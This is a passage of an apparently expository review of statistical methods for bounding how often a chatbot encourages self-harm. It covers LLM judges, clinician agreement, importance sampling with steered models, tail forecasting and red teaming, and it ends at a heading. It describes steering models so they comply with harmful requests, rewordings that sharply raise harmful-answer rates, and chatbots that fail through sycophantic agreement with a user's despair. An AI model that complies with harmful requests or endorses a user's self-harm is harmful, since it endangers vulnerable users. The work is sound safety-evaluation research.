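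With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, the company should expect 32.4 flags, of which 2.4 are correct. Chance alone makes the total vary by about six in either direction, which greatly changes the corrected rate.

| Flags in 30,000 conversations | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 26 | −1 in 6,000 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 32 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 38 | 1 in 3,000 |

A chatbot that fails at exactly the claimed rate would get a negative estimate in about 31% of such tests. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so whenever its judge, which has a specificity of 96.8%, flags less than 3.2% of cases. A company that followed this practice could report a failure rate of zero when its judge was too inaccurate to measure the rate.

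The company also has to estimate specificity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples for this purpose in one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. If the company measured specificity on 1,000 acceptable conversations, the standard error would be 0.1 percentage points, ten times the claimed failure rate. Reducing that error to half the claimed rate would take about 400,000 human-labelled conversations.

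A poor judge adds a further problem, because it makes the divisor *s* + *c* − 1 small, which magnifies every error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting this divisor, known as Youden's J, before relying on a corrected score. In the invented service, J is a respectable 0.799, but the estimate is still unstable because the false-alarm rate is ten times the failure rate.

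Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same relation into a pass-or-fail test of whether the failure rate is below a limit. Under their rule, even a company that knew its judge's error rates exactly could claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 only if the judge flagged 23 or fewer of 30,000 conversations. A chatbot that never failed would get 30 false flags on average, so it would pass only about 11% of the time. The company would need about a million conversations to give that chatbot an 80% chance of passing. Feng and colleagues caution that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and their main simulation used a limit of 25%.

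### Having people check the judge

The company can avoid most of this by having people read every flagged conversation. In the example, they would read about 32 conversations, which would take a few hours. If they reject every flag as a false alarm, the bound returns to 3/(*n* × *s*). Human review also lets the company use a judge that flags conversations more readily. If looser instructions raised sensitivity to 95% and lowered specificity to 99%, reviewers would have about 300 flags to read, but the company would need 31,600 clean conversations instead of 37,500.

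Someone also has to read a random sample of the conversations the judge passed, because reading only the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), an author read 29 turns in which automatic detectors had found no mistreatment, and identified some in four of them. The sample was small and not fully random, but it showed that the detectors had missed cases.

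Reading a sample of the conversations that the judge did not flag can show that it misses a common fault, but this check is much weaker for a rare one. If the company's reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no encouragement of self-harm, the failure rate among unflagged conversations could still be 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed rate. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 and find none, so the judge would have saved them no work.

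Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. People label a random sample of conversations, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

judge's flag rate in the large set − (judge's flag rate in the labelled sample − true failure rate in the labelled sample)

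The part in brackets measures how much the judge overcounts, so the method needs no separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the method's estimates vary less in large samples than those from the Rogan-Gladen correction.

For very rare failures, though, the judge adds little. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the basic version's estimate for the invented service would have about ten times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone, because false alarms far outnumber failures in the labelled sample. A refined version adjusts the weight given to the judge. Here that weight would be about 0.07, and even unlimited judge labels would help only as much as about 6% more human labels.

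These methods also depend on how the tester selects conversations for people to label. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) points out that every item needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. A keyword search breaks this rule because conversations without the keyword can never enter the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) follows the rule by using a risk score only to set each item's chance of selection, not to label the item.

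Because failures are scarce, a company will want to add extra ones to the set that people label. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference then gives biased results, because failures are more common in the labelled set than in the test. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge is as good at spotting the added failures as the ones in the test.

### Where the true failures come from

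That condition is hard to meet, and the simple bound 3/(*n* × *s*) also depends on it. Suppose the company tries its judge on 50 true failures and it catches 40. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but at 95% confidence it could be as low as 68%, which would raise the requirement to about 44,000 conversations. The limits on sensitivity and on the failure rate can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the guaranteed confidence that both hold is only 90%. At the claimed rate, people would also have to read about 500,000 at-risk conversations to find 50 natural failures, and even more if the chatbot were safer.

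The company could instead plant examples written by clinicians or by a model instructed to misbehave. Planted examples may be more blatant than natural ones. Suppose the judge detects 95% of open encouragement but only 40% of subtle encouragement, such as warm agreement that a user has thought things through. Testing it on a planted set with only open cases would give a sensitivity of 95%. If half of the natural failures are subtle, the true sensitivity is 67.5%, and the company needs 44,400 clean conversations rather than 31,600.

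Failures from older or weaker models are less artificial, but a judge may grade some models more accurately than others. Fiedler had the same judge, Gemma 4 31B, mark two models' answers to biology questions. Youden's J was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models could make the worse model appear better. Testers can also assume limits on the judge's error rates, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does, but they must justify those limits.

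The most detailed check of a judge for conversations about suicide concerns VERA-MH, an open-source test in which one language model plays users in distress and another grades the chatbot. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, generated 90 conversations between three chatbots and ten invented users, whose risk ranged from none to immediate. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five criteria, including whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human care. Four language models then rated the same conversations with the same form. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases, and the models gave the same rating in 77% to 85% of them.

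Those figures mostly describe a fault other than encouragement. If they did apply to encouragement, the company would need between 35,300 and 38,800 clean conversations. Of the clinicians' 322 ratings of "high potential for harm", 282 concerned something the chatbot had left out, most often a question about suicidal thoughts. Only ten cited information about suicide methods, and one cited excessive validation. With three raters per conversation, the ten ratings about methods could have come from as few as four conversations, far too few to estimate how often a judge catches encouragement.

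False alarms were also common. The GPT-4o judge chose "high potential for harm" in 53 (about 6%) of the 868 comparisons where a clinician had chosen "best practice" or "suboptimal". At that rate, 30,000 conversations would give reviewers about 1,800 false alarms to read for each criterion. A narrower question about encouragement might produce far fewer.

The clinicians and all the authors worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a later version of the test with 100 invented users and up to 35 questions for the judge, most of them yes-or-no. But they still rely on the earlier study as evidence that the judge agrees with clinicians.

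### When clinicians disagree

A judge's sensitivity can only be measured if there is a right answer to compare its verdicts with. OpenAI calls the 71% to 77% agreement among its clinicians "fair", but some of that would occur by chance. If two clinicians each marked a random 30% of replies as undesirable, they would agree on 58% of all replies. Correcting for that much chance agreement would put OpenAI's figures at 0.31 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

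The VERA-MH clinicians scored 0.77 on a scale of this kind, called Krippendorff's alpha. The GPT-4o judge scored 0.81 against their consensus, but a consensus is steadier than any one person's ratings, so the higher score doesn't make the judge better than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, the overall figure was 0.76.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much less agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of harm. For each quality, real differences between replies accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings. Replies to suicidal users were among the categories the psychiatrists disagreed about most, out of ten, with ratings differing from the average by about 0.6 points on a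 five-point scale.

Two psychiatrists disagreed too regularly for carelessness to explain it. When rating whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, one gave 170 replies a 4, and the other gave 163 of those same replies a 2. Both understood the question well enough but had different standards. In interviews, the stricter one wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the more lenient one accepted a referral to professional help.

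Spring Health's clinicians shared an employer, trained together and used a form with 30 specific items, whereas Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different outlooks and asked them about broad qualities. A detailed form prevents many disagreements by specifying what counts. High agreement then shows that people can apply the form consistently, but a different group might have written a different form. Even with the form, the most common disagreement among Spring Health's clinicians was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Some of these disagreements may have come from slips or unclear wording, since a single answer could move a rating from one extreme to the other.

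None of these studies had graders judge only whether a reply endorsed, urged or helped with suicide. Clinicians would probably agree more about that than about tone or disclaimers, except in borderline cases such as fiction about suicide.

If the disagreement is noise, more raters will reduce it. Suppose clinicians grade the whole test, and each misses 20% of failures independently of the others. A majority vote of three would catch about 90% of them, and the number of conversations required would fall from 37,500 to about 33,500.

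If clinicians disagree about what counts as harm, a majority vote hides the disagreement. Suppose three clinicians read the same 30,000 conversations. Two find no encouragement, but the third consistently counts fiction about suicide and finds six failures. Ignoring any missed cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 by the majority's standard and about 1 in 2,500 by the stricter one. The clinicians would agree on 99.98% of the conversations but still disagree about whether the company had supported its claim.

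## How can failure rates too low for ordinary testing be estimated?

If a test of 30,000 conversations finds no failures, it only gives an upper limit on the failure rate. To measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20%, the company behind the invented service would need about 25 failures, and so about 250,000 at-risk conversations. For a rate of 1 in a million, it would need about 25 million conversations, and the judge's false alarms would far outnumber the 25 real failures.

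A tester with access to the model's inner workings can use importance sampling, which takes less computation. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails often, then reweights those answers to estimate how often the original fails.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Take one message from a user in distress and send it to the chatbot again and again. The elicitation probability is the probability that one fixed input makes the model produce a failure when its answer is sampled. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the chatbot gives the answer *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if that answer is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable. The elicitation probability is the sum over all possible answers:

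μ = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

That sum has too many terms to add up one by one, so a tester has to estimate it from a sample of answers. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can give about 10⁴⁷ different answers even if each is only ten tokens (words or parts of words) long, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026).

Let *q*(*x*) be the probability of the same answer under the altered version, known as the proposal model. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

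μ = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

The tester can now estimate the sum by drawing *N* answers from the proposal, giving each failing answer the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and each acceptable answer zero, and averaging the weights. If the proposal gives a failing answer 1,000 times as often as the chatbot does, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every failing answer the chatbot can produce. Testers can use the same method to estimate the failure rate in one population of users from results in another.

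Anyone who has both models can easily compute the weights, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words and word pieces.

Suppose the chatbot openly urges self-harm in 2 of 100,000 answers to this message and quietly agrees with the user's reasons in another 8, so it fails in 1 of 10,000 answers overall. The table compares two proposals.

| Failing answer | Chatbot | Proposal A | Weight under A | Proposal B | Weight under B |
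|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open urging | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Quiet agreement | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 8 |

Proposal A fails in half of its answers. A sample of 1,000 answers contains about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.0002. These weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate typically varies by about 3% from sample to sample. Direct sampling would need about 10 million answers to be as precise.

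Proposal B also fails in half of its answers, but nearly all of its failures are open urging. In 99 tests out of 100, a sample of 1,000 answers contains no quiet agreement. The 500 or so failures each have a weight of 0.00004, so the estimate is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining test, the sample contains one quiet agreement with a weight of 8, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 125, 80 times the true rate. The average over many tests is still correct, but any single test gives an estimate that is far too low or far too high.

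Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts, which shows where B goes wrong:

variance = (μ²/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

Here *r* is the share of the proposal's answers that fail, and *D*, the chi-square divergence, measures how far the proposal's mix of failures differs from the chatbot's own. Both proposals have an *r* of about 0.5, but *D* is 0 for A and about 32,000 for B. With 1,000 answers from B, the standard error is eight times the true rate. With 1,000 answers from the chatbot itself, it is about three times the true rate, so using B is worse than sampling from the chatbot directly.

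Testers often check the weights by computing an effective sample size, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. This check is misleading for B. In the 99 tests that miss quiet agreement, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is about 500, which wrongly suggests a reliable estimate. It drops to about 1 only in the test that finds the missing failures.

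### A test against 10,000 direct samples

The most direct application to chatbot safety so far is *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026). They build the proposal by steering the model under test, which means adjusting its internal activity while it writes so that it complies with harmful requests more often. They derive the adjustment from contrasting sets of safe and unsafe examples, and can vary its strength. A stronger adjustment produces more failures, but also answers that the original model would hardly ever give.

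They use two corrections to keep the proposal close to the original. One is mixing, which blends the steered model's probabilities with the original's at each step. If the original gives the next word a probability of 0.2 and the steered model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 200. Making the original 10% of the blend raises the word's probability to 0.0209 and brings the ratio below 10. Mixing also guarantees that the proposal can produce anything the original can, although it may do so very rarely.

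The other correction is to have the steered model write only the first part of the answer and the original model finish it. After the switch, both probabilities are the same at every step, so the rest of the answer doesn't change the weight. Without the switch, a 5% difference between the probabilities, in the same direction at each of 200 steps, would change the weight by a factor of about 17,000.

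That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the steering, the share of the original in the blend and the point of the switch. The ideal proposal would produce only failing answers, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal μ, and a single sample would give the exact rate. Nobody can build that proposal without already knowing the answer, so Angell and colleagues look for the closest available one with a technique called the cross-entropy method. They generate answers under randomly chosen settings, weight the failing ones as before, and pick the settings that make the following sum largest:

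Σ *w*(*x*) *h*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

where *w*(*x*) is the weight. The sum is large when the proposal gives high probability to the failures that the original model is most likely to produce. They ran this search on a tenth of the requests and then used one group of settings for all of them.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models, using 313 plain requests that a model ought to refuse, taken from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). For each request, they drew 1,000 answers from the proposal and compared the weighted estimate with one based on 10,000 answers drawn directly from the model. A smaller language model judged which answers were harmful. The weighted estimates generally agreed with the direct ones and used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

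The results from Angell and colleagues support the method well for failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, but only loosely for the 1 in 10,000 that the invented company claims. If a request fails once in 10,000 answers, 10,000 direct samples will contain no failure 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left requests with no observed failures out of the comparison, so it includes the rarest failures only where direct sampling happened to find one. Even when direct sampling finds ten failures in 10,000 answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

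The saving is also far smaller than the 10,000-fold gain of proposal A in the invented example, because a real steered model distorts the mix of failures. Still, a 10-fold saving cuts 250,000 answers to 25,000.

They tried the same approach on two faults that ordinary questions can bring out, inventing facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with only 20 questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault. The sycophancy result may be more relevant to self-harm than the results for harmful requests, since a chatbot that agrees too readily can endorse a user's despair.

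### Requests that fail only once in thousands of tries

Sampling 10,000 direct answers to each request also revealed many failures that a single answer missed. The second column below gives the share of the 313 requests that got a harmful answer when the model always picked its most likely next word. The third gives the share that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
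|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can also change with the number of answers sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests when each had about 1,000 answers.

Judging errors could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 acceptable answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge can't have been that unreliable on Olmo-3-7B's answers, because it flagged none of them for 82% of the requests. It may have made more errors on the other models' answers, which may include more half-refusals that are hard to grade.

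False alarms can also distort the weighted estimates. Under proposal A, an ordinary acceptable answer has a weight of about 2, since the chatbot gives such answers about twice as often as the proposal does. If the judge wrongly flags one of them in a sample of 1,000, the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 480. But a tester can remove most of this error by reading the few flagged answers with the largest weights.

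### Failures the proposal never produces

Proposal B almost never produced quiet agreement. A real proposal could miss a form of failure entirely in any sample of practical size. A tester couldn't tell from the results, because the estimate would be low, the weights would be steady and repeating the test would give the same answer. Yang and colleagues write that the weights a tester sees "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". The problem remains with mixing, which makes the missing answers possible, but perhaps only once in a billion tries.

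This makes importance sampling much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. A tester can check a high estimate by reading the answers that produced it, but a low estimate may mean either that failures are rare or that the proposal produces the wrong kinds of failure. The bound from 30,000 conversations without a failure doesn't depend on a guess about what failures look like, so the company can't replace it with a lower estimate from importance sampling.

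The quality of the proposal varies by request. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested Angell and colleagues' method on selected harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 1,024 answers per estimate, ran each test five times and compared the averages with results from 10,000 direct samples.

| Type of request | Direct estimate | Angell and colleagues' method | Its effective sample size | Liu and colleagues' method |
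|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 5.9 | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 4.7 | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 1.0 | 0.31% |

For disinformation, only 2.3% of the proposal's answers were failures, a lower rate than the original model's without steering. Drawing 1,024 answers directly from the original model would have been more accurate. For illegal goods, the estimate effectively depended on a single answer. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as well as its inventors did. But a company could make the same mistake with its own chatbot, and it would have no direct estimate to compare with.

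Their own method uses the original model instead of a proposal model. It starts with many unfinished answers from that model, each given an equal weight, or share of the probability. At fixed points, the software groups the answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. At the end, the tester adds up the weights of the answers that failed to estimate the failure rate.

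The estimate is correct on average for any way of sorting, but poor sorting wastes effort. In a test with a tiny story-writing model and a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, random sorting found no failures in 91% of runs. With the better settings, the average estimate over 40 runs was within 5% of the true rate. Estimates from individual runs still varied by more than the true rate, and the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

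Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when a tester changes the definition of failure after the test. They first set a strict threshold for toxic stories, then lowered it and reused the same samples. With the original threshold, the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was within about 3% of the direct estimate. With the loosest threshold, it was 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on answers that met the strict definition. The main version of Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 2%. If the invented company used Angell and colleagues' method and later decided that fiction about suicide counts as encouragement, it would have to build and test a new proposal instead of just regrading the old samples.

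Yang and colleagues point out that building one also takes examples of the failure, which may be almost as hard to find as the failure rate is to measure. Their method instead trains a copy of the model towards something that tends to accompany the failure, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion, and it worked where direct sampling was impractical. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it reduced the computation needed by an average factor of more than 800, even after counting the training.

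Those estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, or a factor of about 16. The events were artificial, such as the appearance of a particular word, because checking the estimates required knowing the true probabilities. Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for encouragement of self-harm.

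### Access to the model, and longer conversations

To steer a model and calculate how much weight to give each result, a tester needs the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have them, but outside researchers who use the API don't. A regulator would have to get access or ask the company to run the test. The calculation would also have to account for any filters or instructions that the public app adds.

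All of Angell and colleagues' tests used a single message and a single answer, on models that don't reason at length before replying. They propose a formula for longer conversations but have not tested it. The tester would need a simulated user to respond to each answer. With *n* turns, the weight becomes the product of the weights for each of the chatbot's replies:

*w* = [*p*(*x*₁)/*q*(*x*₁)] × [*p*(*x*₂)/*q*(*x*₂)] × … × [*p*(*xₙ*)/*q*(*xₙ*)]

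where each probability depends on everything said up to that point. The simulated user's messages drop out of the ratio because the same simulator writes them in both cases. The judge then decides whether the whole conversation contains a failure.

Weights can become extreme in long conversations because they multiply over turns, as they do over words. If each reply were three times as likely under one model as under the other, 20 replies would give a factor of about 3.5 billion. The company could limit this by steering only one or two replies and leaving the rest to the original chatbot, but it would then have to know where conversations tend to go wrong. The company would also be measuring the failure rate with simulated users, who may not react to a bad reply as a person in crisis would.

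### From one message to all the messages users send

The claim is about the failure rate over all at-risk conversations, so estimating the elicitation probability of one message tests only a tiny part of it. If each conversation were a single message and answer, the overall failure rate would be the average elicitation probability of the messages users send. A tester needs to know how these probabilities are distributed, and especially how high they are for the worst messages.

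Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, stated an early version of this problem. They had the model always choose its most likely next word, so that only the inputs were random, and asked how often a random input would make it produce one particular word. The models had only one to four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run more than 4 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

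Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that raised the chance of the target word, then reweighted them. These methods did best, but their estimate is zero unless they find at least one input that triggers the word. This makes the task much like red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail.

Wu and Hilton's alternative can estimate a failure rate without finding a failure. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a statistical distribution to that activity and calculates how often it would be extreme enough to produce the target word. They compare this to a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but calculating how often that code should appear is easy. In their tests, this method outperformed direct sampling but not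 importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to these small models and found that estimates of zero are common for the rarest outputs. They argue that testers should decide beforehand how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. When they penalised both errors about equally, their own method, which searches through the model's internal activity in stages, often did best. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's alternative method did best because it tends to overestimate. The second ranking seems more relevant to a claim about self-harm.

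### Forecasting the worst message

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, measures the elicitation probability of a few hundred inputs and uses the highest values to predict the highest among many thousands. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods and storms. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of only three kinds of distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume it follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

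They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher probability gives a higher score. If *S* is the share of inputs that score at least ψ, the Gumbel assumption implies that, among the highest scores,

ln *S* ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of *n* inputs, they set *S* to 1/*n*, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

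Suppose the company running the invented service makes such a forecast. It measures 1,000 messages and finds that 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. If the trend follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of messages shrinks −ln *p* by a third.

| Share of messages | Elicitation probability at least | Source |
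|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Among 100,000 at-risk messages in a week, the company should expect about one on which the chatbot fails at least once in 60 tries. The average elicitation probability over all messages would still be only about 1.3 in a million, well within the claim. But more than 90% of that average would come from messages rarer than 1 in 1,000, so a tester who perfectly measured the elicitation probability of 1,000 random messages would usually underestimate the average.

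To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model generate up to 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 of these questions and used them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000.

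However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have typically been off by a factor of more than 1,000. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual question can change its slope.

Jones and colleagues' method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, underestimated the risk from the worst message 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

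In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence or key word, because measuring how often a model gives any harmful answer takes many samples. This misses answers that give the same harmful information in other words. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 questions and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere in each answer. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. That test covered only substances for which no question in a sample of 100 had drawn the key word in more than half of its answers. The method was right 75% of the time when predicting whether any question in the larger set would do so.

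They also forecast the chance of at least one failure among a given number of questions, which suits harms where a single failure could be catastrophic. This forecast is less useful for the invented company, whose claim allows ten failures a week, because at that rate at least one failure is nearly certain. The company would need to forecast the average instead.

Every forecast assumed that later questions would come from the same source as the first ones. The hypothetical company could satisfy this assumption for a while by sampling test messages from its own traffic, but not by writing them itself.

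### Small changes of wording

Two messages that mean the same thing to a person can have very different probabilities of eliciting a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to spread xenophobic views, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer went from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

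The lowest of these estimates deserve little trust because each came from only about 500 weighted answers and the proposal may have missed some forms of failure. But direct sampling confirmed the higher ones. For a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to each original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. With the rewordings, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A typical rewording would have made less difference, because they had picked the worst of 25 versions.

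This weakens any test the invented company runs with only one wording per scenario. It also suggests that rewording a scenario gives more new information than sampling more responses to the same wording.

Angell and colleagues then used the rewordings to forecast the worst of *n* new requests. If *F*(τ) is the share of measured requests with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of the new ones exceeds τ is

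1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the measured requests exceed τ, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new ones will. The measured set contained 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the forecasts were accurate when checked against the other 70%. But if the random split was by wording, as the description suggests, most requests had versions in both sets. In that case, the result shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting results for new requests. The forecast also uses only measured values, so it assigns zero probability to anything worse than the worst request already measured. Jones and colleagues' fitted line can extrapolate beyond that request, but with larger errors.

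### How many answers until the first unsafe one?

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) ask how many times a model can answer a given message before it first gives an unsafe answer. They use survival analysis, which doctors use to study how long patients live. If a patient is still alive when a trial ends, doctors know that the patient survived at least that long. Similarly, if a message has drawn 500 safe answers when the budget runs out, researchers know that the first unsafe answer takes more than 500 attempts.

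If each answer to a message independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, there is a 90% chance that the first 1,053 answers are all safe. Davidov and colleagues try to predict this number of answers from the message's text alone, so that they don't have to sample thousands of answers to each new message.

The researchers first train a program to make the prediction, using messages for which they have already sampled many answers. On a separate set of messages, they check how often the prediction is too high and adjust it until the true number is at least as high as predicted for about 90% of messages. They spread a limited number of answers over this second set so that the check stays stable. The guarantee holds even if the program predicts poorly or successive answers to one message depend on each other, but a poor program will give bounds too low to be useful.

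In the main test, a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed the opening halves of 99,442 sentences from a public collection. An automatic classifier labeled each completion as toxic or not. After about 30 million completions, the adjusted bounds held for close to the intended 90% of sentences at every budget tested.

A 90% guarantee is far too weak for the company's claim because it allows 1 message in 10 to break its bound, and those messages could fail on the first answer. The guarantee also doesn't hold within every group of messages. If the company treated the messages with the highest predicted numbers as safe, more than 10% of them might break their bounds. Davidov and colleagues also warn that a change in the kinds of messages users send, or errors by the classifier, could invalidate the bounds. The method is better suited to flagging risky messages for extra checks than to certifying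 a very low failure rate.

### No test yet on self-harm

None of the experiments described here measured encouragement of self-harm. Angell and colleagues used 313 requests covering illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate, disinformation, violence and sexual content. Jones and colleagues' misuse tests concerned dangerous substances. Davidov and colleagues studied toxic sentences, and Wu and Hilton studied single words.

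Conversations about suicide differ from most of these in how failures arise. The opening of a model's answer usually determines whether it refuses a request for dangerous information, so steering only the opening can work. Encouragement may instead develop over many warm replies, with no request to refuse. A proposal that only makes refusals less likely might, much like proposal B, produce plenty of method information and farewell notes but hardly any quiet agreement.

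Before relying on the method, a developer could check for this by taking failures that real users have already encountered, with their consent or in anonymised form, and calculating how likely the proposal is to produce each one. If a known failure is far less likely under the proposal than under the chatbot, its weight is very large and the proposal is unsuitable. This check takes one calculation per reply and no new sampling. It can rule out a bad proposal but can't detect a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

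## What can deliberate attempts to make the chatbot fail show?

A red team tries to make the invented service fail rather than waiting for the 1 conversation in 10,000 that goes wrong. It writes messages it expects to cause trouble, reads the replies and adjusts its approach. Within an hour, it may find a reply that encourages self-harm.

If a red team gets the chatbot to encourage self-harm even once, any claim that it never does so is false. But the company's claim allows ten failures a week, so a single failure is compatible with it. The finding is still useful, because developers can fix the failure and clinicians can read the conversation and judge how serious it is.

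Someone has to confirm that a reported failure is real before it can count as evidence. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of language-model tools for finding security weaknesses, describes a test that reported many successful attacks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which the scoring program counted as successes because it only looked for certain words. Such programs flag about 90% of real successes but also about 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of attacks really succeed, about six out of seven reported successes are false.

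### A success rate describes the attacker too

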